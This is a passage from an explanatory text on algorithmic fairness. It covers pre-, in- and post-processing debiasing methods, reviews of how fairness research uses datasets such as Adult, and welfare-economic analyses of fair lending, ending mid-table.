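Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders described one of the best-known pre-processing methods, reweighing, in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination* (2012). Reweighing gives each person a weight so that sex and income are unrelated in the weighted data. Across the whole dataset, 23.9% of people earned more than $50,000. If women earned that much at the same rate, there would be 3,874 high-earning women, but there are 1,769. Each of them therefore gets a weight of 3,874/1,769, or 2.19. The same calculation gives the other weights.

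| | Women above $50,000 | Other women | Men above $50,000 | Other men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in the data | 1,769 | 14,423 | 9,918 | 22,732 |
| Number expected if sex and income were unrelated | 3,874 | 12,318 | 7,813 | 24,837 |
| Weight | 2.19 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 1.09 |

The learning algorithm then multiplies the penalty for each mistake by the person's weight, so a mistake about a high-earning woman counts more than twice as much as before. The method is attractive in practice because it works with any algorithm that accepts weights. Amsterdam later tried it in a live model for detecting welfare fraud.

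Reweighing does not guarantee that the classifier satisfies demographic parity. Suppose 24% of the men and 24% of the women in the weighted data are high earners, but the features predict income better for men. A model might assign 30% of the men an 80% chance of being high earners and the rest no chance, while assigning every woman a 24% chance. With a threshold of one half, it labels 30% of the men and none of the women as high earners.

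In-processing methods build the constraint into training. In *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (2018), Alekh Agarwal and colleagues turn the constrained problem into a series of ordinary ones. They describe it as a game between a learner, which tries to minimise mistakes, and an auditor, which penalises the learner for violating the constraint. The game goes as follows when the only constraint is that the men's rate may exceed the women's by at most ε.

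1. The learner trains an ordinary classifier.
2. The auditor measures the gap. If it is larger than ε, the auditor raises a penalty, λ, on the men's rate minus the women's.
3. The penalty becomes a charge for labelling any man a high earner and a bonus for labelling any woman one. The learner trains again with these costs.
4. The two repeat the second and third steps until neither can gain much by changing. The final classifier is a mixture of all the ones trained along the way, and picks one at random for each new person.

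If λ is 0.1 and a mistake adds 1 to the loss, the charge for each man in Adult is 0.15 and the bonus for each woman is 0.30. The bonus is larger because there are fewer women, so each one changes her group's rate by more. For somebody with probability p of being a high earner, the learner should choose the label with the lower expected loss. It should label a man a high earner if (1 − p) + 0.15 is less than p, that is, if p is above about 57%. For a woman the threshold is about 35%. The penalty therefore has the same effect as a separate threshold for each sex, as long as the learner can tell men from women. Agarwal and colleagues need to know people's sex only during training. If the finished classifier can't use it, it has to rely on other columns that are correlated with sex.

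Post-processing methods leave the trained model unchanged and change how its scores become decisions. Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro set out the standard one in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016). Each threshold gives a group a false positive rate and a true positive rate, and plotting these pairs produces a curve for each group. Equalized odds requires the same pair for both groups, so the method chooses the pair with the lowest loss among those achievable for both.

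Usually one group's curve is lower, because the model predicts less well for that group. Suppose the model's best pair for women is a false positive rate of 20% and a true positive rate of 70%, and that it can reach 20% and 85% for men. To lower the men's true positive rate to 70%, the method ignores the scores of a random 23% of men and gives each of them the positive label with a probability of 20%. The false positive rate for men as a whole stays at 20%, while their true positive rate falls to 0.77 × 85% + 0.23 × 20%, or about 70%.

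The men who lose out this way do so without benefit to any woman, which is odd for a method meant to be fair. Hardt and colleagues answer that the method gives institutions a reason to collect better information about a group they predict badly for, because those bad predictions now make all their decisions worse. This argument is reasonable for a bank that can afford better data, but it has little force for a dataset from 1994. Hardt and colleagues also propose a weaker criterion, equal opportunity, which equalizes only the true positive rate. Separate thresholds can usually meet it without a lottery.

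### What researchers study

Several reviews have counted how much fairness research works this way. In *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness*, Nepomuceno and Petrillo (2025) searched a database of academic publications for computer science papers mentioning both "software" and "fairness". They found 1,722 and, after screening and following citations, kept 95. Adult appeared in 48 of these, ahead of a set of German loan records called German Credit (37) and ProPublica's COMPAS data (30).

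Laufer, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Four Years of FAccT*, read all 224 papers that the field's main conference published from 2018 to 2021 and labelled each by topic, method and data. They found the same three datasets at the top, but a much smaller share for Adult. It appeared in 14 of the 75 papers that used an existing dataset (18.7%), or 6% of all the conference's papers. Neither study's figure is the share for the field as a whole, and the gap between the two comes largely from their samples. The conference also publishes law, philosophy and interview studies, while a search for "software" mostly finds papers by engineers who need a dataset to test their tools on.

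In *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), Alessandro Fabris and colleagues documented more than two hundred datasets used in fairness research and found that Adult, COMPAS and German Credit were the most popular. Researchers had used German Credit to study sex discrimination, but Fabris and colleagues point out that it does not reliably record sex, because single men share a code with some of the women.

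Papers rarely discuss such problems. *(Unfair) Norms in Fairness Research* (Chien, Bergman and colleagues, 2024) studied 139 papers from two conferences between 2018 and 2022, selecting only those that stated a formal definition of fairness and involved a model that makes decisions. Only 15.9% of them acknowledged any limitation of their data. Nearly three quarters of the datasets whose origin the study recorded came from the United States, and most papers divided people into two groups, such as male and female or Black and white.

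The reviews disagree about which kind of method is most common. Chien and colleagues found that in-processing was the most common in every year but one. Nepomuceno and Petrillo found that post-processing was, with 45 studies against 33 for pre-processing and 30 for in-processing. They count any work on a trained model as post-processing, including software that only searches for bias, so not all 45 studies change thresholds or predictions.

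Nepomuceno and Petrillo agree more closely with Laufer and colleagues about what researchers mean by fairness. In Nepomuceno and Petrillo's sample, 56 studies dealt with fairness between groups, 36 with fairness between individuals and 2 with causal definitions. Most often, studies looked for bias (75 studies), and only 21 tried to explain where it came from. Six dealt with the stage at which somebody decides what the model should predict. Laufer and colleagues likewise found that most papers on fairness concerned unequal outcomes between social groups, and few concerned fair procedures.

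*How is fairness measured in practice?* (Putman, Lewis and Rudoler, 2026) is the broadest of these reviews. It covers 312 articles from 2015 to early 2025, found through three databases, in which researchers evaluated an algorithm's predictions on real data in fields including healthcare, education and criminal justice. In 81% of the articles, fairness meant the absence of a statistical difference between groups or individuals. The articles used 144 different metrics in total. Three quarters justified their choice by citing earlier papers that had used the same metric, and fewer than 5% offered evidence that it suited the situation.

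Putman and colleagues also checked whether anyone affected by the algorithm had helped to plan the fairness analysis or advised on it. Of the 312 articles, two had involved people who would apply the algorithm. None had involved the people it would be applied to, so researchers decided what counted as fair treatment without hearing from them. Researchers may have consulted these people in other work, since the sample excluded interview studies that evaluated no predictions.

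In *A Sociotechnical View of Algorithmic Fairness*, Dolata, Feuerriegel and Schwabe (2021) looked for the assumptions behind such work. They selected 166 articles from four computer science conferences and 114 from highly ranked journals in other fields, and classed each article's approach as mainly technical or mainly social. These add up to 280, though their abstract gives the total as 310. They found technical papers that assume a formula can fully capture a legal or moral idea, that definitions of fairness are interchangeable, or that a method that works on old public data will work in a different place and time. A paper may make only some of these assumptions, and they mention several papers that avoid them.

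They also criticise many writers on the social side for treating all technical methods as one thing. The differences between methods can matter a good deal to the people involved. A lottery among the better-predicted group and a heavier weight on high-earning women are both "debiasing", but they change decisions about different people, for different reasons.

### Do the methods work on their own terms?

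A researcher could accept all these criticisms and still say that the methods achieve their purpose of reducing a gap with little loss of accuracy. Several studies have tested this claim, starting with the dataset.

In *Retiring Adult* (2021), Frances Ding and colleagues show that results on Adult depend on its income threshold of $50,000. In 1994 that figure was at the 76th percentile of American incomes, but at the 88th for Black people and the 89th for women. The positive class therefore contains few members of the groups whose treatment researchers want to study. When Ding and colleagues rebuilt the dataset with actual incomes and moved the threshold, the size of the gaps between groups changed, and so did the accuracy lost by using fairness methods to reduce them. Findings about the "cost of fairness" on Adult therefore partly reflect a threshold that was chosen for a prediction exercise.

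They then built larger replacements from more recent census surveys, with data for each state and several years. A model adjusted to meet a fairness criterion in one state could violate it in another. Researchers still use Adult, however. Nepomuceno and Petrillo updated their search in September 2025 and found it in half of the studies they reviewed, though some of those studies are older than the replacements.

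André Cruz and Moritz Hardt compared the methods in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2024), after hundreds of papers had reported better results than the 2016 post-processing method. They trained thousands of models on several datasets and found that, for equalized odds, no method they could test did better than adjusting the thresholds of the most accurate model available.

Cruz and Hardt trace the earlier reports to two mistakes. Some papers had compared a new method built on a strong model with post-processing applied to a weak one. Others had compared a method that allowed a small gap with one that allowed none, which is bound to reduce accuracy more. To correct for this, they take a model trained under a constraint and choose new thresholds for each group that make it as accurate as possible, ignoring the constraint. This roughly recovers the unconstrained model, so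 they can compare the methods on equal terms. Hardt helped develop the method that performed best, but the comparison is careful and a theoretical result now supports it.

Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, consider every possible rule for making a yes-or-no decision from a prediction, including rules that use the protected attribute. They ask which rules are on the frontier, meaning that no other rule does better on fairness or on benefit to the decision-maker without doing worse on the other. For a wide range of criteria, the rules on the frontier estimate each person's probability of the outcome and apply a separate threshold to each group. This holds whether the researcher uses pre-processing, in-processing or post-processing. In one of their examples, an in-processing method produces different thresholds for two groups although it is never given people's group membership.

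This counts against the view that some methods avoid treating people differently by group. Any method that meets the criterion well will come close to using a separate threshold for each group, whether openly or not. The objection to separate thresholds in criminal courts, that everybody should face the same standard, therefore applies to all three kinds of method.

Wilms and Heitz find that under certain criteria, such as predictive parity, the best rule on the frontier can, oddly, set an upper threshold for a group, so that it selects people with a lower probability of the outcome and passes over those with a higher one. If 80% of the people selected from one group have the outcome and only 60% of those selected from the other do, selecting people from the first group who are less likely to have it is one way to make the figures match. But their framework is wider than most, because it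 covers rules of justice other than equality, such as making the worse-off group as well off as possible, and can count what a decision is worth to the person who receives it.

The theorem assumes that somebody knows the probabilities or can estimate them well. In *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2024), A. Feder Cooper and colleagues tested how stable the estimates are by training many copies of a model on random resamples of the same data and measuring how often two copies agreed about a person. If 50 copies out of 100 label somebody a high earner and 50 do not, two copies picked at random will agree slightly less than half the time, and that person's label depends almost entirely on which copy the researcher happened to keep.

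There were many such people in the standard benchmarks. Cooper and colleagues combined the copies and made no prediction where they disagreed too much. On most of the benchmarks, the groups' error rates were then close even without a fairness method. Much of the unfairness that papers had reported and removed may therefore have been noise from a single training run. The procedure leaves open what should happen to people who get no prediction, since a bank, for example, would still have to make a decision about them. Small groups add to the noise, and Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, recommends replacing single estimates of a gap with statistical tests that take a group's size into account.

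Researchers who use benchmarks also assume that they can change whatever they like. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) studied colleges that cannot. Many colleges buy software that predicts which students will fail to finish, so that advisers can contact them early. The vendor controls the model, and the college can do little except adjust the scores it produces.

McConvey and colleagues had 168,550 student records from a public college in Ontario, but no access to the vendor's model. They trained a replica of the same general type, treated it as a black box, and applied six post-processing methods to its output. In this system the positive class is success, so a false positive means that no adviser will call a struggling student. The methods moved such mistakes from one group of students to another but did not consistently reduce the disparities. Two of them helped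 groups that were already better off, because the researchers' implementation treated the smaller group as the disadvantaged one. That can be wrong at this college, where there were fewer international students than domestic ones but the model predicted success more often for the international students.

These results come from one college and a replica, and they don't contradict Cruz and Hardt, who tested a single criterion with a method designed for it. McConvey and colleagues adapted six methods and judged them on three criteria, for groups defined by age, gender and residency. That is closer to what a college would face. The college would have to know which groups were disadvantaged before choosing a method, and the software does not identify them.

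### Closing a gap in an unjust world

Even a method that worked perfectly would only reduce a gap to ε. Fazelpour and Lipton (2020), in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, ask why anyone should expect this to make the world more just. They borrow the distinction between ideal and non-ideal theory from political philosophy. Ideal theorists first describe a perfectly just society and then judge the actual one by how far it falls short. Non-ideal theorists start with a particular injustice that people can reasonably complain about, and ask what causes it, what would help and who ought to act.

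Fazelpour and Lipton see most fairness research as ideal theory on a small scale. A researcher imagines a world in which, say, sex makes no difference to who gets the favourable decision, picks a metric for how far this world is from that one, and adjusts a model until the distance is small. Fazelpour and Lipton argue that the adjusted model is not necessarily more just, because a gap that would be absent from a just world can have many causes in this one, and removing it in the wrong way may leave those causes in place or make them worse.

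Their best example is a graduate programme in computer science that wants to admit men and women at equal rates, using a model that may not use sex. A common type of in-processing method then rewards whatever distinguishes female applicants from male ones. In the data that Lipton and other colleagues had analysed, this included the applicant's subfield. The method favoured applicants in areas that more women had chosen, such as human-computer interaction, and marked down those in male-dominated areas such as machine learning. The overall rates became equal, but the women who benefited were in the areas that least needed more women, and a woman who applied to work on machine learning had a worse chance than before. If applicants learn how the model works, women also have a new reason to avoid the areas where they are rare.

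The metrics also treat gaps of the same size alike, regardless of which group is behind or why. In American universities, white students are underrepresented relative to East Asian students, and Black students are underrepresented relative to white students. Both gaps violate demographic parity, but only the second follows from a history of discrimination against the group that is behind.

Parity compares people with each other, so it can also miss injustices that do not depend on a comparison. Fazelpour and Lipton imagine a judge who refuses parole to everyone without reading the files. The judge satisfies parity because the refusal rate is the same for every group, but still wrongs each prisoner by not considering their case.

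On Adult, the ideal might be a world in which as many women as men earn more than $50,000. A classifier with ε at zero reproduces one feature of that world, the equal share of positive labels, by wrongly labelling 3,150 women as high earners. Whether this helps them depends on how the label is used, since it could bring them loans they want, loans they can't repay, or a refusal of some benefit meant for people on low incomes. Lily Hu and Yiling Chen have shown on this dataset that a stricter constraint can leave both groups worse off. The classifier also leaves the causes of the pay gap unchanged, whether they lie in hiring, promotion, schooling or the division of childcare.

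Fazelpour and Lipton accept that nobody can recognise the pay gap as an injustice without some idea of how things ought to be. Following Elizabeth Anderson, they keep ideals but treat them as hypotheses about what would solve a problem, which people should revise if acting on them fails to help. They also apply this approach to the impossibility theorems. An institution controls only its own predictions, while the base rates result from what many others have done over decades. The theorems prove that no institution can remove every disparity at once by changing its predictions, not that fairness is impossible.

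The natural reply is that algorithm research is one part of a division of labour. A data scientist at a bank can't change what employers pay women, but somebody still has to decide how the bank's model will treat the women who apply this year. Economists can study the causes of the pay gap and legislators can act on them, while computer scientists work on the part they understand. Rediet Abebe and colleagues defend this view carefully in *Roles for Computing in Social Change* (2020). They accept that much technical work takes the status quo for granted, but argue that computing can measure a social problem precisely, make people specify exactly what they want, and show where a technical fix cannot succeed. The impossibility theorems showed one such limit. Fazelpour and Lipton themselves allow that fairness metrics are useful for finding disparities worth investigating.

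This is a good defence of individual papers. Nobody expects the inventor of a training method to reform the labour market too, and a method can be valuable even if some users misapply it. The defence is weaker for how the field's results get used, because a division of labour only works if somebody does the other jobs and the results are combined. Only 13 of the 95 studies in Nepomuceno and Petrillo's mapping had authors from both universities and companies, and the rest were purely academic. Fazelpour and Lipton add that companies can treat a parity metric as a certificate of fairness and do nothing further. They cite a hiring platform that used demographic parity alone to claim that its system was "proven to be free of gender and ethnic bias".

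The work was also divided at the Ontario college, where the vendor built the model, the college was responsible for its effects, and advisers worked through the list of students the model produced. The college recorded a student as unsuccessful if she failed her courses, ran out of money or transferred to another institution. McConvey and colleagues kept that definition to make their test realistic, so every fairness result they report depends on it.

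## Bank loans: judging fairness constraints by people's welfare

An approved loan benefits a borrower who repays, but a borrower who defaults can end up worse off than if the bank had refused. Research on fair lending usually counts approval as a benefit in both cases. In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) found that when a bank adopts either demographic parity or equal opportunity as a fairness criterion, a disadvantaged group's average credit score can rise, stay the same or fall.

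Narayanan complains more broadly that the statistical properties of algorithms have "at best a nebulous relationship" with what happens to people. Welfare economists study how much better or worse off a public policy makes each person, and how to weigh one person's gain against another's loss. Several researchers have applied methods from welfare economics to machine learning, often using loans as the example.

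### When a loan helps the borrower

In the model that Liu and colleagues built, each applicant has a credit score, and the score determines the probability p that the applicant would repay a loan. Repaying raises the score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150, so the average effect of a loan is

75p − 150(1 − p) = 225p − 150.

This is positive only if p is above 2/3. If a default costs the bank four times what a repaid loan earns, the bank's average gain is p − 4(1 − p), or 5p − 4, in units of the profit on a repaid loan. So it wants to lend only when p is above 0.8. Below 2/3, both sides lose on average, but applicants between 2/3 and 0.8 would benefit on average from loans that the bank does not want to make.

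The bank requires a higher chance of repayment than a borrower needs for a loan to raise their score on average. Liu and colleagues assume this for most of their results, because a bank loses the amount it lent when a borrower defaults but earns only interest when the borrower repays. They prove that under this assumption a bank that maximises profit never lowers a group's average score. The assumption would fail for a lender that recovers most of its money through collateral or fees. If a default costs the lender only as much as a repaid loan earns, it will lend to everyone whose chance of repaying is above 0.5, and the scores of borrowers between 0.5 and 2/3 will fall on average.

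The effect of a fairness criterion on a group depends on how many more of its members the bank approves. Suppose that in group A, 20% of applicants have a 90% chance of repaying, 20% have a 70% chance and 60% have a 50% chance. In group B, 80% have a 90% chance and 20% have a 50% chance. Without a fairness constraint, the bank approves everyone with a 90% chance, which is 20% of group A and 80% of group B. If it then approves more of group A, starting with the safest applicants, the group's average score changes as follows.

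| Share of group A that the bank approves | Average change in score across group A |
|---|---|
| 20% | +10.5 |
| 40% | +12 |
| 60% | +4.5 |
| 72% | 0 |
| 80% | −3 |

Liu and colleagues call the graph of these figures the outcome curve. It rises as long as the bank is adding people who benefit on average, and then falls.

Under demographic parity, the bank still picks the shared approval rate that earns it the most. On average, it gains 0.5 on a loan to somebody with a 90% chance of repaying, but loses 0.5 if the chance is 70% and 1.5 if it is 50%. Its choice therefore depends on the size of the groups.

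- If group A makes up less than a quarter of applicants, the bank approves 80% of both groups, and group A's average score falls by 3 points.
- If group A makes up between a quarter and a half, the bank approves 40% of both, and group A's average rises by 12 points instead of 10.5.
- If group A makes up more than half, the bank approves 20% of both. Nothing changes for group A, while three quarters of the people in group B who would have received loans no longer do.

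Small minorities are most at risk of harm, because the bank will make many bad loans to a small group so it can keep making good loans to a large group.

Equal opportunity (equal true positive rates) isn't reliably safer than demographic parity. Liu and colleagues show that it can avoid harm that demographic parity causes, for instance when the two groups' scores have the same spread but one group's scores are lower throughout. They also found cases where equal opportunity causes harm that demographic parity avoids. In the example, if group A is a tenth of all applicants, the bank has to approve about 85% of group A to match group B's true positive rate, and group A's average score falls by almost 5 points. Equal opportunity can also make the bank approve fewer people from the disadvantaged group than it would with no constraint.

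### A simulation with real credit scores

Liu and colleagues also ran the model on 301,536 credit scores from 2003, with records of who then fell at least 90 days behind on a debt. They simulated a bank whose applicants were 18% Black and 82% white. When a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, demographic parity lowered the average score of the Black group. Equal opportunity and plain profit maximisation raised it by similar amounts.

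When a default cost ten times as much as a repaid loan earned, none of the three policies lowered the Black group's average. By the calculation above, such a bank lends only to people with at least a 91% chance of repaying. It turns away many more applicants who would benefit from a loan, so a criterion that makes it lend more can help more people.

The loans are simulated, and the 75 and 150 points are assumptions. Liu and colleagues also assume that a refusal has no effect. They say that a refused application does little to a credit score compared with a default, and that the model can be changed to include harm from refusals. But somebody who can't borrow for a training course or a car may lose much more than points on a score. If refusals do that much harm, approving more people looks better than it does in the simulation.

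The case against parity is also weaker if the scores are biased. Liu and colleagues show that if a bank underestimates how likely members of a disadvantaged group are to repay, it approves too few of them, and fairness criteria are less likely to cause harm. This is a substantial concession because past discrimination is one of the main reasons for proposing such criteria.

They suggest that a bank could instead directly raise the disadvantaged group's average score as far as possible without giving up more than a fixed amount of profit. In the example, if the bank could afford to, it would approve 40% of group A, regardless of how many people it approved in group B. The extra loans would eliminate its profit on group A. Somebody would have to decide whether to ask that of a bank, and the bank would need reliable predictions of how loans affect borrowers.

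### When borrowers come back

Fairness may cost the bank less than it seems to. In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) adapted the lending model so that applicants return to the same lender with their new scores. They asked when a policy that seems, on old data, to sacrifice profit for fairness is actually better for the lender as well.

A lender just breaks even on a loan to an applicant with an 80% chance of repaying. The loan raises her score by 30 points on average. If she repays, she comes back as a more profitable customer, and if she defaults, the lender can refuse her next time. If the lender refuses her now, it loses the chance to gain a more profitable customer.

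Valdrighi and colleagues distinguish two measures of fairness. The Rawlsian measure counts only the worse-off group's burden, and pursuing it never lowers either group's approval rate. They prove that a lender that gives Rawlsian fairness too little weight does worse than a fairer one, provided that disadvantaged applicants at the break-even point end up costing the lender less if it accepts them than if it refuses them. The egalitarian measure is the gap between groups, which the lender can also close by refusing more of the advantaged group. Under this measure, the result also requires the lender's gains on the disadvantaged group to outweigh its losses on the advantaged group. In tests on credit score data where the lender counted only the results of loans it had made, policies with a small weight on fairness again did worse than fairer ones.

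However, a lender's measured performance can also improve because its applicants are doing worse. Suppose the lender measures how often its predictions are right. Rejecting somebody with a 60% chance of repaying is a mistake 60% of the time. If that person takes a loan, defaults, and now has a 20% chance of repaying, rejecting them is a mistake only 20% of the time, so the lender's accuracy rises. Valdrighi and colleagues prove that gains of this kind can occur under both measures of fairness, so a gain for the lender is poor evidence of a gain for its customers.

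### The planner's problem

Welfare economists start with the people whom a decision affects. They imagine a planner who has a limited amount of some good to distribute and wants to make

W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

as large as possible. Here u₁ is the first person's utility, meaning how well off that person is, and w₁ is the weight that society gives to it. The weights add up to 1, and W is the social welfare function. A utilitarian planner gives everybody the same weight, while a planner who follows the version that economists name after John Rawls gives all the weight to whoever is worst off.

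Hu and Chen (2019), in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, run this calculation backwards. They take the decisions that a classifier has already made and ask what weights a planner would need in order to choose the same ones. If the good is divisible, like an amount of credit, let mᵢ be what person i would gain from a little more of it. At the planner's best distribution, wᵢ × mᵢ must be the same for everyone. Otherwise the planner could increase W by moving some credit from a person with a lower product to a person with a higher one. So each weight is inversely proportional to the marginal gain:

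wᵢ = k/mᵢ,

where k is a constant that depends on how much credit there is. Suppose another $100 of credit would be worth 10 units of utility to a poor borrower and 2 to a rich one. A planner who is content to leave things as they are must be giving the rich borrower's welfare five times as much weight.

Hu and Chen extend this to yes-or-no decisions by using the whole gain from a positive decision. When a loan cannot be divided, the decision gives only a lower limit on the ratio between two people's weights. If a bank with one loan to make gives it to somebody who gains 2 and refuses somebody who would gain 10, the first person's implied weight is at least five times the second's, but it could be fifty times. Even if the bank never thought about weights, the calculation describes its decisions in terms that people can argue about. Economists have long studied the weights implied by taxes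 and social programmes.

### A stricter constraint that helps nobody

Hu and Chen next ask what happens to people when a researcher tightens a fairness constraint by lowering the permitted gap ε in the kind of constrained training standard on Adult. They measure a group's welfare by the share of its members who receive a positive label. Their answer uses Pareto dominance. One outcome Pareto dominates another if it leaves nobody worse off and somebody better off, and most economists would never deliberately choose a dominated outcome.

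Hu and Chen find that tightening the constraint can leave both groups worse off. Suppose a bank's classifier approves 30% of men and 12% of women, and after retraining under a stricter constraint it approves 26% and 11%. The gap shrinks from 18 points to 15, but fewer men and fewer women get loans. Nothing in the training procedure prevents this. Hu and Chen prove that someone who always prefers the stricter constraint will sometimes pick a Pareto dominated outcome. On the Adult dataset, both groups' shares of positive labels go up and down as ε changes, and some stricter settings are worse for both.

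There are also ranges of ε in which the classifier's loss increases and its fairness measure improves, but everyone gets the same decision as before.

The proof covers the linear support vector machine, a method that separates two classes with a straight boundary. The fairness constraint limits the covariance between group membership and people's distance from the boundary, as a proxy for the gap between groups, which is hard to compute with directly. Hu and Chen argue that many other methods and constraints behave in the same way. Hu and Chen compare groups by averages, so an outcome that is worse for both groups could still be better for some individuals.

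The result shows that a stricter fairness constraint is not always better, but few careful users need to assume that it is. They can train at several values of ε, count the approvals in each group, and discard any setting that is worse for everyone. Deciding what to count is the more serious difficulty. In the example from the lending model, raising group A's approval rate from 20% to 80% makes the group four times better off by Hu and Chen's measure, but by Liu and colleagues' measure it turns an average gain of 10.5 points into an average loss of 3.

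### Choosing from behind a veil of ignorance

A researcher can make welfare the constraint instead of checking a fairness constraint against welfare afterwards. *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance* (Heidari, Ferrari and colleagues, 2018) does this with a thought experiment that Rawls made famous. The fairest model is the one you would choose if you knew you would be one of the people it makes decisions about, but not which one.

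They assume that a person who receives benefit b gets utility b^α. If α is 1, you care only about the average benefit, as a utilitarian would. If α is between 0 and 1, extra benefit matters less to people who already have a lot, and you will accept a lower average to avoid the risk of getting little yourself. With a slightly different formula, α can also be zero or negative, and as it falls towards minus infinity, only the worst-off person counts, a rule economists call maximin.

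Suppose three models give three applicants the following benefits.

| | First applicant | Second applicant | Third applicant | Sum (α = 1) | Sum of square roots (α = ½) | Lowest benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 25 | 1 | 1 | 27 | 7 | 1 |
| Model Q | 9 | 9 | 4 | 22 | 8 | 4 |
| Model R | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 | 7.3 | 6 |

A utilitarian would choose P, the maximin rule selects R, and somebody with moderate aversion to risk would choose Q. A rule that only minimised inequality would also select R, but it would rate a model that gave each applicant 1 just as highly. When two models provide the same average benefit, Heidari and colleagues' welfare measure gives the more equal one a higher score, but it also gives a model a higher score if everyone gets more. They regard this as the main advantage of welfare over measures of equality.

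The researcher sets a floor, τ, for average utility and trains the model to minimise its loss while keeping average utility at or above that floor. For many common methods, this is as easy to compute as ordinary training, and it doesn't require knowing anyone's group membership. In experiments on the COMPAS data, raising the floor narrowed the gaps in error rates between racial groups and reduced accuracy, largely by giving more people the favourable prediction.

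That follows from how Heidari and colleagues define a benefit, which is the amount by which a prediction exceeds what the person deserved. In the COMPAS experiment, a correct prediction counts as 1, a wrongly unfavourable one as 0, and a wrongly favourable one as 1.5. They note that maximising welfare alone would mean giving everybody the favourable label, so only the concern for accuracy limits how many people receive it. A bank using the same values would count a loan to someone who later defaults as the greatest benefit it could provide. If the benefit function were based on what happens to borrowers, the same method would approve far fewer than all applicants.

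### Merit and profit

Some economists think the most popular fairness criteria mainly concern the bank's interests. Kasy and Abebe (2020), in *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, object to predictive parity and equal error rates on three grounds. The criteria allow any inequality that can be justified by "merit", which means whatever the decision-maker wants to predict. They cover only how one algorithm treats people, not how it affects inequality in the wider population. They also compare groups with each other, so they don't measure inequality within groups.

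The objection about merit is easiest to see with a bank that can predict repayment perfectly. Suppose 80 of 100 applicants from one group would repay and 40 of 100 from another. The bank lends to exactly those people, so it makes no errors and satisfies the criteria. It would satisfy them even if the second group repaid less often because employers refuse to hire its members. If the bank tried to compensate by also lending to some members of the second group who would not repay, it would violate predictive parity, although it might reduce inequality overall. The bank would also satisfy the criteria if nearly all of the loans in both groups went to people with rich parents.

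Kasy (2024) proves in *Algorithmic Bias and Racial Inequality* that if a decision-maker's profit is close enough to its maximum, predictive parity and equal error rates both nearly hold. He concludes that the conflicts between criteria that the impossibility theorems describe disappear when the decision-maker maximises profit.

This is true only if maximum profit means something unusual, the profit of a bank that knows in advance who will repay. A real bank can make as much profit as its information allows and still fall far short of that maximum. In the earlier example, the unconstrained bank lends to everyone on whom it expects a profit and to no one else. Of the people it approves, 90% repay in both groups, so predictive parity holds. But it approves 88% of the people in group B who would repay and only 29% of those in group A. The criteria therefore still conflict in practice, and a regulator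 who insisted on equal true positive rates would be asking this bank to lend differently than it wants to. Kasy is more convincing when he says that the criteria take the bank's goal as given.

Demographic parity avoids the objection about merit, since it ignores who would repay. But equal treatment does not produce equal welfare if people start from different positions. Kasy gives the example of a decision that adds the same amount to everyone's welfare in a society where one group starts with less. Equal approval rates preserve the gap, and closing it would require a higher approval rate for the worse-off group.

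Kasy and Abebe propose two other questions, which are how an algorithm affects the distribution of income, health or whatever else matters to the people concerned, and who gets to choose the algorithm's objective. To study the second question, they use implied weights, much as Hu and Chen do, but they interpret a high weight as a sign of power. On that interpretation, a lending model that serves only wealthy customers shows that those customers' interests are the ones that count at the bank.

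A bank might reply that its job is to lend money, and that it would not survive if it chose borrowers by how much they need a loan. Kasy allows a compromise that gives some weight to the decision-maker's profit alongside applicants' welfare. He also thinks bias is worth studying as one of the causes of unequal welfare, though he rejects it as the definition of injustice.

### Correct predictions as a scarce good

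Ordinary training for accuracy already involves a choice about how to weight people's welfare. Rosenfeld and Xu (2026), in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, point out that accuracy is an average over people, and so has the form of a social welfare function. Maximising it treats each person as gaining one unit from a correct prediction and nothing from a wrong one, and counts everyone's gains equally.

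Rosenfeld and Xu illustrate the problem with a school that has money to help some students pass a final exam. The school selects the students whom a model predicts the help would work for. The model doesn't account for how much each student would gain from passing. Some of the selected students may not want the help, which leaves places empty, while others may learn to look like good candidates. They think that fairness constraints also leave out much of this. A constraint can make some benefit equal across groups, but it can't express the aim of increasing that benefit. With an explicit welfare function, a policymaker could give extra weight to students from poor families, or require that each student reaches some minimum.

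To use such a function, the school has to know what a correct prediction is worth to each person. Asking them does not work, because everybody has a reason to exaggerate. Sadi, Saig and Rosenfeld (2026) solve this in *Welfare-Optimal Classification with Accuracy Auctions* with an auction held before training.

1. Each person in the training data bids an amount for a correct prediction.
2. The learning algorithm multiplies the penalty for each mistake by that person's bid, so it tries harder to be right about people who bid more.
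3. Anyone for whom the trained model is right pays the lowest bid that would still have secured a correct prediction. Everyone else pays nothing.

Under these rules, your best strategy is to bid what a correct prediction is worth to you. Suppose it is worth $10 and any bid of $3 or more would get you one. You pay $3 whether you bid $10 or $50. If you bid $2, you pay nothing but lose a correct prediction worth $7 more to you than its price. The argument requires that raising your bid never makes the model's prediction about you worse, which Sadi and colleagues prove for a broad class of methods.

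Most people pay nothing to use the trained model, because it would be right about them even if they bid zero. For common linear methods, Sadi and colleagues prove that the number of people who pay has an upper limit that does not grow with the size of the training data. In their experiments, often only a handful of people paid.

The auction suits cases in which people want the truth about themselves, such as a medical diagnosis or career advice. It suits loans less well, because an applicant usually wants approval even if the bank's prediction is wrong. Bids also depend on what people can afford. A correct diagnosis may matter as much to a poor patient as to a rich one, but the rich patient can bid more, so the auction gives more weight to diagnosing that patient correctly. Sadi and colleagues simulated people's valuations from existing datasets, so their experiments do not show how real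 people would bid.

### Parity as equal expected utility

The welfare approach can also be used to defend parity, as Joachim Baumann, Corinna Hertweck, Michele Loi and Christoph Heitz do in *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML* (2022). They ask what a decision is worth to the people who receive it, which of them have equal moral claims to that benefit, and how it should be distributed. If it should be distributed equally, people with equal claims should have the same expected utility whichever group they belong to. The standard fairness criteria are special cases of this requirement.

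| Criterion | People with equal claims | Utility |
|---|---|---|
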